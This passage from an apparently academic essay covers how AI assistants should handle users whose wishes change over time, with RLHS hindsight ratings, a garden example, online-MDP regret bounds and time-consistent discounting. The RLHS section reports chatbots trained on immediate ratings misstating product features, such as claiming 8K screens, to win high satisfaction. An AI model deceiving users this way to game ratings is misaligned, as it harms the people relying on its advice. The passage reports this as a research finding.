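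The "final" judgment in RLHF also comes too early, when the rater finishes reading and before anyone has acted on the answer and found out whether it was good.

### Waiting for the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens if evaluators learn the outcome before they rate a conversation. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, so an AI system can earn a high rating by making the prospects look better than they are. In *RLHS*, a language model simulates what the user does after the conversation and what results, and the evaluator sees this before giving a rating.

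The main setting is a shop where a chatbot knows the features of three products, and a customer who needs, say, an 8K screen has to ask it about them. A customer who buys nothing gets a true utility of 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product gets −1. For a suitable product, the true utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

In one set of experiments, a larger language model played both the customer and the evaluator. Training a small model, Llama-2-7B, on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight ratings lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18.

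The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, trained in each of the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that later ratings can be better. But the experimenters had assigned each participant a requirement that stayed the same between the two ratings, so participants learned something new but had no reason to change what they wanted.

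The theory behind the method also holds preferences fixed. Liang and colleagues prove that an evaluator who sees $N$ steps of consequences misjudges the difference in value between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 0.13 with 40 steps. On these assumptions, the longer the wait, the better the guarantee. If the person's wishes change during those 40 steps, though, the evaluator knows more about the outcome but may no longer care about what the user originally asked for.

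*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected delayed ratings from people using chatbots in their own lives. For two weeks, a browser extension prompted eight participants to rate a conversation straight away and again when a related email arrived. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Participants changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer 40 times, and lowered it 32 of those times. Of the five qualities rated, only trust showed a statistically significant change ($p = 0.045$), which is weak evidence because the study had only eight participants and ran five tests.

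The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then heard from a colleague that the policy no longer applied. Another consulted several papers after a conversation and raised their ratings for accuracy and relevance. Both had learned something, but a third participant's change sounds more like a change of standards, since they said the repeated surveys had made them more critical of the chatbot's supportive replies.

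Real outcomes take time to collect. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had raters imagine someone following the advice for several months, which is quicker but gives the raters no new facts. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests that models could learn from what users later do, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. But a person may return an item because it is faulty or because they have changed their mind, and the return alone doesn't show which.

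### Whether later approval justifies an earlier act

Philosophers have argued about whether someone's later approval can justify what was done before they gave it. Parfit thought that a person's future reasons have authority in the present, and he criticized subjectivism, which bases reasons on a person's desires, for failing to account for this. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit is partly right, since future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation. Justifying the final-reward objective would require a much stronger claim, because it gives the final wishes all the authority at every step.

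*Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) offers an argument for later approval. Suppose you know that if you marry you will prefer being single, and if you stay single you will prefer being married. Bykvist argues that how you feel about a life while you are leading it is what counts, and that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant. This favors the later self, because the earlier self can only imagine living with the decision.

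L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience also weakens the earlier self's position. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what people want in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. But as Carroll and colleagues summarize it, Paul concludes that decisions that change the self have no rational basis, which doesn't give the later self authority either. Bykvist's principle is also awkward for the final-reward objective, because the gardener at steps 0 and 1 is actually leading that part of the life and wants vegetables.

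Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* against relying on later approval. Such reasoning often seems sound. When Harman had to choose between working on a paper and going to a movie, she realized that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child should wait, even though she can predict that she would love the child and reasonably be glad she had it.

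Harman explains this by a difference between beliefs and preferences. Beliefs always aim at the truth, so it may make sense to defer to a later self who is at least as well informed. Preferences can reasonably depend on whom one loves, and that changes. The young mother is glad because she is attached to a particular child, an attachment she doesn't have when she decides. She could admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably not wish that she had. Being glad later is a sign that working on the paper was the better choice, but the mother's later gladness isn't a sign that she was right not to wait.

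In many of Harman's examples, the choice produces the later attachment, so the person would be glad whichever way they chose. Exogenous change is different, because the gardener will love flowers at step 3 whatever the assistant does. The rest of Harman's argument still applies. At step 3 the gardener can reasonably be glad that the assistant grew flowers from the start, but that gladness comes from a taste the gardener didn't have at step 0, and it doesn't show that growing flowers was right at step 0.

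## Scoring each step by the wishes held at that step

The initial-reward and final-reward objectives both pick the wishes of one moment and score the whole episode by them. The real-time objective scores each step by the wishes the person holds at that step. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\big],$$

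where the subscript now changes whenever the person does. Carroll and colleagues give the intuition behind it: only the person living through a moment should get to evaluate that moment.

They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to optimizing this objective, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment and the system is trained to maximize total clicks. A chatbot would also come close if users rated every reply as it arrived and the developers trained it to maximize the sum of the ratings. Recommenders are a poor example of exogenous change, though, because what they show people affects what those people come to like.

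### Planning backward from the last step

Adding $\theta$ to the state doesn't determine which evaluation to use, so the designer must choose one. If the designer chooses the real-time objective, the enlarged state $(s, \theta)$ and the reward $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ form an ordinary MDP. The agent needs to know the person's present state of mind, but not earlier ones.

The standard way to solve such a problem is dynamic programming, which starts at the last step and works backward. Let $V_t(s, \theta)$ be the highest expected real-time total the agent can still get from step $t$ onward. After the last step there is nothing left to get, so $V_H = 0$, and before that

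$$V_t(s,\theta) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,\theta'} \mathcal{T}_S(s' \mid s,\theta,a)\,\mathcal{T}_\Theta(\theta' \mid \theta)\,\big[R_\theta(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s',\theta')\big].$$

When the person's wishes change exogenously, the action $a$ appears in $\mathcal{T}_S$ but not in $\mathcal{T}_\Theta$, so the agent can't raise its score by making the person easier to please. This removes Carroll and colleagues' main criticism of the objective.

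The resulting policy is time-consistent. The score for step 3 depends on what the person wants at step 3, whether the agent calculates that score at step 0 or at step 2. An agent that reconsiders halfway through therefore scores the remaining steps the same way as before and has no reason to abandon its plan.

In the garden example, the person wants flowers at steps 2 and 3, so the most the assistant can earn there is 2 points, by growing flowers twice. At step 1, growing vegetables adds another point, which makes 3. That leaves the choice at step 0:

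| Action at step 0 | Points at step 0 | Best total for steps 1 to 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow vegetables | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Grow flowers | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Work on the greenhouse | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Plant permanent vegetable beds | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The assistant grows vegetables twice and then flowers twice, which scores (2, 2, 4). It never starts the greenhouse, because the harvest would arrive when the person no longer wants vegetables. The person at step 0 may object, since the greenhouse is worth 6 points by the vegetable reward and the assistant's plan is worth only 2.

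The assistant may still give up something now for a wish that never comes. Suppose again that the person switches to flowers at step 2 with probability $p$ and otherwise wants vegetables to the end. If the assistant grows vegetables twice and then grows whatever the person wants, it gets 4 points either way. If it starts with two steps of work on the greenhouse, it gets 2 points when the person switches and 6 when they don't, or $6 - 4p$ on average. So it starts on the greenhouse whenever $p$ is below 1/2. At $p = 0.4$ the average is 4.4, but if the person switches, the assistant drops the greenhouse and gets (0, 2, 2).

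By convention, the formula scores a step by the wishes held when the step begins, although the person's wishes may have changed by the time it ends. If the designer used the wishes at the end of each step instead, the flower reward would score step 1, and the assistant would grow vegetables once and flowers three times. The difference is small when steps are short, but if a step lasts a whole growing season, the person's wishes may change between planting and harvest.

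### When both reward functions favor the other plan

Suppose the episode has two steps, and the person wants vegetables at step 0 and flowers at step 1. A landscaper offers two planting schemes, X and Y, and the assistant has to order one of them as a package.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person wants | vegetables | flowers | |
| Scheme X yields | 3 flowers | 3 vegetables | |
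| X by the vegetable reward | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| X by the flower reward | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| X by the reward held at that step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scheme Y yields | 2 vegetables | 2 flowers | |
| Y by the vegetable reward | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Y by the flower reward | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Y by the reward held at that step | 2 | 2 | 4 |

X scores higher than Y under both reward functions, 3 to 2, but the real-time totals are 0 for X and 4 for Y, so the assistant orders Y. The case is not normatively ambiguous, since X is optimal under every reward function the person has, and the right choice was supposed to be obvious in such cases.

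For a garden, though, Y seems better. X produces more of everything, but always at the wrong time. X earns its 3 points under the vegetable reward from vegetables that arrive after the person has stopped wanting them.

The same numbers can describe a case where X looks better. At thirty, a woman enjoys her work and cares most about being able to stay in her own house when she is old. At seventy, she no longer minds where she lives and cares most about having been at home when her children were small. In X, she stays home with her children and later keeps the house. In Y, she works through those years and later moves near her friends, which she enjoys at seventy. At both ages she would choose X for her life as a whole, and it's hard to see why an assistant should overrule her. But no formula that uses only the numbers can favor Y for the gardener and X for her.

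The conflict can arise only if what the agent does at one step affects what it can do at another. Without such effects, a plan that is optimal by every reward function takes, at each step, an action that is best by all of them, including the one the person holds at that step. Such a plan therefore also has the highest real-time total.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the objective also goes against all the reward functions, but for a different reason. A person can be in two states of mind, each with its own reward function. In the first, leaving them alone scores 5 a step and influencing them scores 0. In the second, the scores are 25 and 20. Leaving the person alone scores 5 points more in both states, but influencing them puts them in the second state for the next step, where either action scores 20 points more. Over two steps starting in the first state, an agent that influences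 the person at the first step gets 0 + 25, and one that never does gets 5 + 5. Carroll and colleagues think the agent should leave the person alone, out of respect for their autonomy, and take the example as further reason to doubt the real-time objective.

That example doesn't work under exogenous change. If the person moved between the two states of mind on a fixed schedule, the agent would get the extra 20 points whatever it did, and it would do best to leave the person alone. X and Y show that the agent can still go against both reward functions when it can't influence the person's wishes.

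### Changing the units of one reward function

Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change what the person wants. Doubling the flower reward, for example, leaves its ranking of plans the same, so the final-reward assistant still grows flowers from the first step. The real-time assistant also still takes the actions in the (2, 2, 4) plan, because it always grows what the person wants at that step.

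But suppose the assistant also has one sack of fertilizer, which it can use at any one step. The fertilizer adds 3 points if used on the vegetables and 2 if used on the flowers. The assistant uses it on the vegetables, for a real-time total of 7, because using it on the flowers would give only 6. If every flower point counts double, the fertilizer is worth 4 points on the flowers and still 3 on the vegetables, so the assistant saves it for the flowers. It does the same whenever a flower point counts for more than 1.5 vegetable points.

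If the assistant can divide the sack, the allocation shifts gradually. Let $x$ be the share it uses on vegetables, and suppose fertilizer has diminishing returns, so that the extra reward is $\sqrt{x}$ from vegetables and $c\sqrt{1-x}$ from flowers, where $c$ is the constant. The best share is

$$x = \frac{1}{1+c^2}.$$

The vegetables get half the sack when $c = 1$, a fifth when $c = 2$ and a tenth when $c = 3$. The same thing will happen with money, storage space or anything else that one step can use up at another's expense. (Whether there is a right value for $c$ depends on whether one can compare reward between a person's earlier and later selves at all.)

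Adding a constant to the scores doesn't change how the plans rank here, though multiplying them by a constant can. If every flower score goes up by 20, every plan gains 40 points, because the person holds the flower reward for two steps whatever the assistant does. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the extra 20 points caused the whole problem because the agent could choose how long the person stayed in the state of mind that provided them.

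Carroll and colleagues point out that letting people set the scale, by giving larger numbers to what matters more, invites a kind of strategic voting. If a person's earlier self raises its numbers to get its way, the later self can respond by raising its own, and neither ever has a reason to stop.

### Wishes about other times

Every plan in the garden example has sixteen evaluations, because the person at each of four steps can score all four steps. The real-time total adds up only the four evaluations in which the person scores the step they are living through.

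Some of those twelve are requests about the future. Suppose the gardener at step 0 has promised vegetables to a food bank and tells the assistant to keep growing them even if flowers become more appealing. The vegetable reward might then give −100 to growing flowers at steps 2 and 3. The real-time total of the (2, 2, 4) plan is still 4, so the assistant still switches to flowers. An assistant scored this way would also order Alice's fast food, because she asked it to refuse at an earlier time and the real-time total counts only what she wants that evening.

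A designer could record such requests in the state $s$, where later reward functions can take them into account. If the gardener at step 2 likes flowers but still thinks one should keep promises to a food bank, the gardener's reward function at that step can score vegetables higher. But this helps only if the later self still wants to honor the request, and Alice asked for refusals because she expected that one day she wouldn't want to honor hers.

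The real-time objective also leaves out judgments about the past. For example, some adults are glad they practiced the piano as children. An assistant with this objective can still make a child practice, but only if the adult's later pleasure in playing outweighs the child's boredom. The assistant gives no weight to the adult's opinion that the practice itself was time well spent.

It's unclear how often following a person's current wish counts as a failure. When someone changes their mind, most people would want an assistant to follow the new wish. The objective goes wrong when the person has a special reason to bind their later self, as patients who sign Ulysses contracts do, and it includes nothing that distinguishes those cases from ordinary changes of mind.

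### Related objectives when the agent can't change the wishes

Carroll and colleagues define two further objectives that are meant to keep an agent from influencing people, and both are closely related to this one. Their constrained real-time objective maximizes the same sum, but only over policies that satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

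where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. When the agent can influence people this is a severe restriction, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples only doing nothing satisfies it. Under exogenous change every policy satisfies it, which leaves the plain real-time objective.

The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the wishes the person would naturally have had by then. In the paper, its formula is

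$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

This matches the real-time objective in the garden example, where it is certain how the person's wishes will change. When that is uncertain, the two objectives can differ even under exogenous change. The weights are probabilities from before the episode began, and they stay the same even after the agent has seen what the person wants.

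Suppose the gardener switches to flowers at step 2 with probability 0.6. At steps 2 and 3, the natural-shifts objective gives 0.6 points for growing flowers and 0.4 for growing vegetables, whatever the gardener turns out to want. The assistant therefore always grows vegetables for the first two steps and flowers for the last two. In the 40 percent of cases where the gardener still wants vegetables, it grows flowers even though it can see that the gardener doesn't want them, and its real-time total is 2. Its real-time total averages 3.2, while an assistant with the real-time objective always gets 4.

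The averaging does no harm if the agent has to fix its whole plan in advance and the person's wishes don't affect the garden, because a plan's natural-shifts score then equals its expected real-time total. If the agent can see the person's wishes, the designer could replace the original probabilities with ones that account for what the agent has seen. Under exogenous change, the person's actual wishes are the ones they would have had without the agent, so this replacement gives the real-time objective again.

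### When it is enough to look one step ahead

A myopic agent maximizes only the reward for the present step, $\mathbb{E}[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]$. This is equivalent to dropping the term $V_{t+1}(s', \theta')$ from the dynamic programming equation. The agent loses nothing by dropping the term if its action has no effect on the next state of the world, since the term is then the same for every action. Choosing background music is roughly like this, because playing jazz now doesn't stop the assistant from playing something else in an hour.

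A myopic agent also does as well when the best action for now leaves it as well placed for later steps as any other action would, as in the garden example. The greenhouse and the beds would bring most of their benefit at steps when the person wants flowers, so neither is worth setting up, and a myopic assistant chooses the same (2, 2, 4) plan. If the person wanted vegetables to the end, the myopic assistant would grow them four times for 4 points and miss the 6 points from the greenhouse.

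A myopic agent can also miss investments in wishes the person doesn't have yet. Suppose that at step 1 the assistant can plant bulbs instead of growing anything, and that the bulbs add 3 flower points at step 3. With the real-time objective, it plants them and scores (1, 5, 6). The myopic assistant grows vegetables at step 1 and scores (2, 2, 4) as before. The person at step 1 would prefer the myopic assistant's choice, since they want vegetables and see no use for the bulbs. So an agent with the real-time objective sometimes acts against the person's present wishes in order to satisfy their later ones better.

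Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF for chatbots to the myopic objective, if each turn of a conversation counts as a step, because the training rewards the next reply rather than the whole conversation. They also warn that a system can look more myopic than it is. For example, a video site may choose one video at a time, but pick the one it predicts will keep the user watching longest over the whole session. If its developers keep retraining the predictions on what users do under the latest version, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system gradually approaches the best long-term plan for watch time.

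### Wishes that change without warning

Dynamic programming requires the agent to know the probabilities with which wishes change. Research on online MDPs drops this assumption. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) considers an agent that knows how its actions affect the world but faces a new reward function $r_t$ at every step $t$. The agent sees the whole function only after it has acted. The functions can change in any way, so an adversary could be choosing them. One of the paper's examples is a shop manager who has a good model of demand but must order stock while outside forces change prices and storage costs.

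If $r_t$ is the reward function a person holds at step $t$, the agent's score in this model is its real-time total. No agent can guarantee a high total against an adversary, so researchers compare it with the total that some benchmark would have earned on the same sequence of reward functions. The shortfall is called regret. Static regret uses the best single policy in hindsight as the benchmark:

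$$\text{Regret}_T = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\big(s_t^{\pi}, \pi(s_t^{\pi})\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t^\pi$ is the state that policy $\pi$ would have reached by step $t$.

Even-Dar and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps a set of weights on the actions available in each state. After each step, it shifts weight toward actions that would have had good long-run results under the newly revealed reward function. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

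$$\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T} \le 4\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{\log|A|}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{3\tau\log|A|}{T}} + \frac{4\tau}{T}.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\tau$ is the mixing time, which measures how long the effects of earlier behavior last. The right-hand side shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows, so in the long run the agent does about as well per step as the best fixed policy, however the rewards change.

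The bound can take a long time to shrink. With four actions and $\tau = 1$, it is about 0.07 points a step after 10,000 steps, which is 27 years at one step a day. With $\tau = 5$, it is still about 0.12 after a million steps. These are worst-case guarantees, and an agent may do much better in practice. The proof also assumes that the effects of any starting position fade under every policy. This rules out the permanent vegetable beds, because an agent that had planted them could never recover, however much it learned about the person afterward.

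A more basic limitation is that static regret compares the agent with the best fixed policy. Even-Dar and colleagues show that the fixed policy with the highest long-run average reward across a sequence of reward functions is the one that is best for their sum. Static regret therefore treats the person as having a single reward function, the average of all the ones they held, weighted by how long they held each. This suits someone whose appetite varies from day to day but who would do well on one regular menu much better than it suits someone whose wishes change permanently.

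Suppose an assistant grows either vegetables or flowers for 1,000 steps, and the person wants vegetables for the first 500 and flowers for the rest. A fixed policy that can't use the date earns 500 points whichever it grows. An assistant that grows vegetables throughout also earns 500, so its static regret is zero even though it ignored the change.

### Comparing the agent with a benchmark that changes

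Dynamic regret allows the benchmark to change too. Zhao, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes*, compare the agent with any sequence of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$, including one chosen with full knowledge of the future. They work with losses, but in terms of rewards the definition is

$$\text{D-Regret}_T(\pi_{1:T}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\big(s_t^{c}, \pi_t(s_t^{c})\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

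where $s_t^c$ is the state the benchmark would have reached. If all the $\pi_t$ are the same, the definition reduces to a comparison with one fixed policy. If the sequence is the best possible one for the changing rewards, the benchmark is an assistant that optimizes the real-time objective with perfect foresight. In the 1,000-step example this benchmark earns 1,000 points, so the assistant that grew only vegetables has a dynamic regret of 500.

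The difference also appears in the original garden. Suppose the assistant learns what the person wanted only after each step, and assumes the wish will last. It grows vegetables three times and flowers once, which scores (3, 1, 3). If it can choose only between growing vegetables and flowers, the best fixed choice has a real-time total of 2 and the best changing one has 4. The assistant's real-time total is 3, so its static regret is 2 − 3 = −1 and its dynamic regret is 4 − 3 = 1.

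No agent can keep up with a person whose wishes change unpredictably at every step. If a coin toss decides after each action whether the person wanted vegetables or flowers, the agent will be right half the time on average, while a benchmark chosen with the tosses already known will always be right. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a similar argument to explain why useful guarantees have to depend on how much the benchmark changes. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) describes a common measure of this change, the path length, which is the sum of the distances between the benchmark's successive decisions.

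Zhao and colleagues prove such a guarantee for an agent that goes through $K$ short episodes of $H$ steps each, where the rewards can change between episodes but not within one. A gardener whose wishes change only between seasons would fit this description. With $T = KH$ steps in all, the expected dynamic regret is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{T\left(H\log(|S||A|) + \bar P_T \log T\right)}.$$

The path length $\bar P_T$ measures the total change, from season to season, in how often the benchmark visits each state and takes each action there. A complete change of behavior adds at most $2H$. So if the person changes their mind $m$ times and the benchmark changes with them, the regret per season is at most of the order $H\sqrt{(1+m)/K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten changes of mind in a thousand seasons add little regret per season. If the person changes their mind every other season,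 the bound doesn't shrink as the number of seasons grows, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

An agent doesn't know in advance how often the person's wishes will change, so it is hard to decide how quickly it should adapt. It may overreact to passing fluctuations if it adapts too quickly, or keep serving old wishes if it adapts too slowly. Zhao and colleagues handle this by running several copies of a simpler learning algorithm, each adapting at a different speed, and giving more weight to the copies that have done well so far.

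Forecasts help as well. If the agent guesses the coming season's losses before it acts, their bound replaces the number of seasons $K$ with

$$V_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \ell_k - m_k \rVert_\infty^2,$$

where $\ell_k$ is the actual loss function and $m_k$ is the guess. Even the simple guess that this season will be like the last one can make a large difference. For a gardener who rarely changes, that guess is wrong only in the seasons right after a change, so the bound depends mainly on how many times the person changes their mind and hardly at all on how many seasons pass. Zhao and colleagues also show that guarantees of this kind run into impossibility results when the agent acts in one endless stretch instead of separate episodes.

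Zhao and colleagues note that when rewards are noisy, an agent that follows the best policy for each round will fit the noise. A benchmark that changes less often is then a better standard for judging the agent. For an assistant, this would mean following a person's lasting changes of mind but not every passing mood, and someone still has to tell the two apart.

All of these bounds assume that the agent learns the full reward function after each step or episode. A gardener would have to rate every possible action in every possible situation, not just this week's vegetables. Researchers have also studied the harder problem in which the agent sees only the rewards for the actions it took. Others have dropped the assumption that the agent knows how its actions affect the world. For that case, still with full information about the rewards, *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization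 in Adversarial MDPs* (2026) reduces the main term of the static regret over $K$ episodes to about $\sqrt{H^3|S||A|K}$ and proves that this rate is the best possible in one regime.

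## Planning by today's wishes as if they would last

The real-time objective scores later steps by later wishes, so an agent that uses it has to forecast them. The current-reward objective doesn't need a forecast. At step $k$, the agent looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=k}^{H-1} R_{\theta_k}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

takes the first action, and then solves the problem again at step $k+1$ with $R_{\theta_{k+1}}$ in place of $R_{\theta_k}$. Every plan covers the whole remaining future, but only its first action is sure to happen.

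A change-ignoring planner makes each plan as if it would choose all later actions by today's reward function. It may lack the information that the person's wishes will change, or its designer may have built it to ignore that information when planning.

### Half a greenhouse

In the garden example, the assistant makes four plans:

| Step | The person wants | Best remaining plan by that wish | Points it promises | What the assistant does |
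|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | vegetables | Work on the greenhouse three times, then harvest | 6 | Works on the greenhouse |
| 1 | vegetables | Work on it twice more, then harvest | 6 | Works on the greenhouse |
| 2 | flowers | Grow flowers twice | 2 | Grows flowers |
| 3 | flowers | Grow flowers | 1 | Grows flowers |

It scores (0, 2, 2). Growing vegetables twice and then flowers twice scores (2, 2, 4), which is better on two of the three totals and equal on the other.

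The initial-reward and final-reward assistants also do poorly in real time, but each gets the highest possible total by one of the person's reward functions. Building half a greenhouse doesn't get the highest total by any of them. It gives the person at step 0 no vegetables, and the person at step 3 no more flowers than the (2, 2, 4) plan does. Growing flowers from the start, at (0, 4, 2), would also have been at least as good on every total.

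The assistant has known since step 0 that the person would switch, so its behavior is time-inconsistent when it drops its plan at step 2. But dropping a plan isn't harmful in itself. Without the greenhouse, the assistant would plan to grow vegetables four times, drop that plan at step 2, and end up with the same (2, 2, 4) as the real-time assistant. The loss comes from the two steps of work that are useful only if the assistant finishes the project.

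How much the assistant loses therefore depends on when the person's wishes change. If the person switches at step 1, the assistant wastes one step of work and scores (0, 3, 3), whereas growing vegetables once and then flowers would score (1, 3, 4). If the person never switches, the assistant finishes the greenhouse and gets 6 real-time points, the most possible.

Ignoring a change can also be harmless when the change is unlikely. Suppose again that the person switches at step 2 with probability $p$. When $p$ is below 1/2, the real-time assistant also starts on the greenhouse, so it behaves identically to the change-ignoring planner. Above 1/2, the change-ignoring planner loses $4p - 2$ points on average.

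The assistant can lose far more if wishes keep changing. Suppose it can start a vegetable project or a flower project. Each needs three uninterrupted steps of work, after which every remaining step is spent harvesting and yields 3 points. For 100 steps, the person wants vegetables for two steps, then flowers for two, and so on. The assistant starts the project that suits the current wish but switches to the other two steps later, so it never finishes either. At step 96, too little time is left for a project to be worthwhile, so it starts simply growing what the person wants at each step. It scores (2, 2, 4), whereas doing this from the beginning scores (50, 50, 100).

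### When replanning leaves the plan alone

The agent keeps to its plan if the reward function stays the same and nothing unexpected happens, as it does under the initial-reward objective. If several plans tie, the agent may switch between them, but it loses nothing. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the plan either.

The assistant also has no reason to change its plan if the new reward function differs from the old one only in how it values steps that have already passed. At step 2, the gardener may decide that the vegetables at step 0 were a waste of time, but this doesn't affect what the assistant should do next.

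A plan can switch from vegetables to flowers without being time-inconsistent. Suppose the gardener says at step 0, "vegetables for the first two steps, then flowers", and still scores steps 2 and 3 the same way when they arrive. The assistant then has one reward function, which depends on the date. Replanning causes trouble only when the person changes how they rank the plans that are still available.

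### Discounting by distance in time

Economists met this problem in people who care less about the future than about the present. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up between date 0 and date $T$. At date $\tau$, the consumer values a plan of consumption $C$ at

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\, u[C(t), t]\, dt.$$

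Here $u$ is the satisfaction from consuming $C(t)$ at date $t$, and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how far that date is from the present. In Strotz's example, a person may look forward to champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday or because the date is soon. The birthday belongs in $u$ because it counts the same whenever the person thinks about it, while the date's nearness changes every day and so belongs in $\lambda$.

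The best plan at date 0 spreads consumption so that a little more would be worth the same at every date, which means that $\lambda(t)\,u_C(t)$ is constant, where $u_C$ is the extra satisfaction from one more unit. When the consumer reconsiders at date $\tau$, the same reasoning requires $\lambda(t-\tau)\,u_C(t)$ to be constant over the remaining dates. One plan can meet both conditions only if the ratio $\lambda(t-\tau)/\lambda(t)$ is the same for every remaining $t$. For this to hold at every $\tau$, the weight has to fall by the same proportion in each unit of time:

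$$\lambda(t) = k^t.$$

Discounting by distance in time is consistent only if it is exponential. With any other weights, the consumer starts a plan that they will later want to change.

For example, suppose someone in 1956 has \$110 to spend over three years and gives this year a weight of 1, next year 1/2 and the year after 1/3. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of spending, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights: \$60 for 1956, \$30 for 1957 and \$20 for 1958. When 1957 arrives, it has a weight of 1 and 1958 has a weight of 1/2, so the person divides the remaining \$50 again, spending about \$33 and leaving about \$17. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the person would keep to the original plan, because 1958 would count half as much as 1957 in both 1956 and 1957.

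Strotz uses the word "spendthrift" for someone who doesn't notice this pattern and keeps spending more than they had earlier planned. The spendthrift is a human example of the change-ignoring planner. Strotz thinks their irrationality lies in failing to account for the coming conflict between their current plan and their later wishes. He doesn't think they should simply obey their first plan, since nobody has a reason to follow a plan just because it used to be the best one.

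A discount rule can stay the same while the reward function changes. Suppose a gardener always cares twice as much about today as about any later day. On Monday, Tuesday's flowers count as much as Wednesday's, but on Tuesday they count twice as much. Formally, let $r_t$ be the undiscounted reward at step $t$, and let $d_t^k$ be the weight that the person gives it at step $k$. The reward function held at step $k$ then scores step $t$ at

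$$d_t^k\, r_t,$$

so changing discount weights are a special case of changing reward functions. The person's earlier and later selves agree about what is good at each date and disagree only about how much each date matters. The change is also exogenous, because the weights change with the clock whatever the agent does. The vegetable and flower rewards don't fit this special case, since they disagree about what is good at the same step.

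### Weights that can change in any way

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) lets the weights depend on the agent's age as well as on distance in time. For instance, people may become less short-sighted as they get older, so a person's weights at forty needn't be their weights at twenty shifted forward in time. The agent has a separate weight vector $d^k$ for each step $k$, numbered from 1. At each step $k$, it follows the policy that is best under $d^k$, as a change-ignoring planner does.

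They call a set of vectors time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the agent would choose the same continuation by its later weights as by its earlier ones. Their Theorem 13 gives the exact condition: for each $k$ there must be a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \qquad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

Each later vector must be a multiple of the first one over the steps that remain.

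One half of the proof follows because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. For the other half, suppose the agent gives step 10 twice the weight of step 11 when it plans at step 1, but weights them equally when it plans at step 5. If it can have either a reward of 0.5 at step 10 or a reward of 0.9 at step 11, it prefers the earlier reward at step 1, since $2 \times 0.5$ is more than 0.9, but the later one at step 5. A similar choice produces a reversal for any pair of steps whose relative weight changes. So all the relative weights have to stay the same, and a single number $\alpha_k$ scales the whole remaining vector.

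Strotz's result follows directly. If the weights depend only on distance in time, then $d_{t+1}^2 = d_t^1$, and by the theorem $d_{t+1}^2 = \alpha_2 d_{t+1}^1$. Each weight is therefore the same multiple of the next, so the discounting is exponential (also called geometric when time is discrete).

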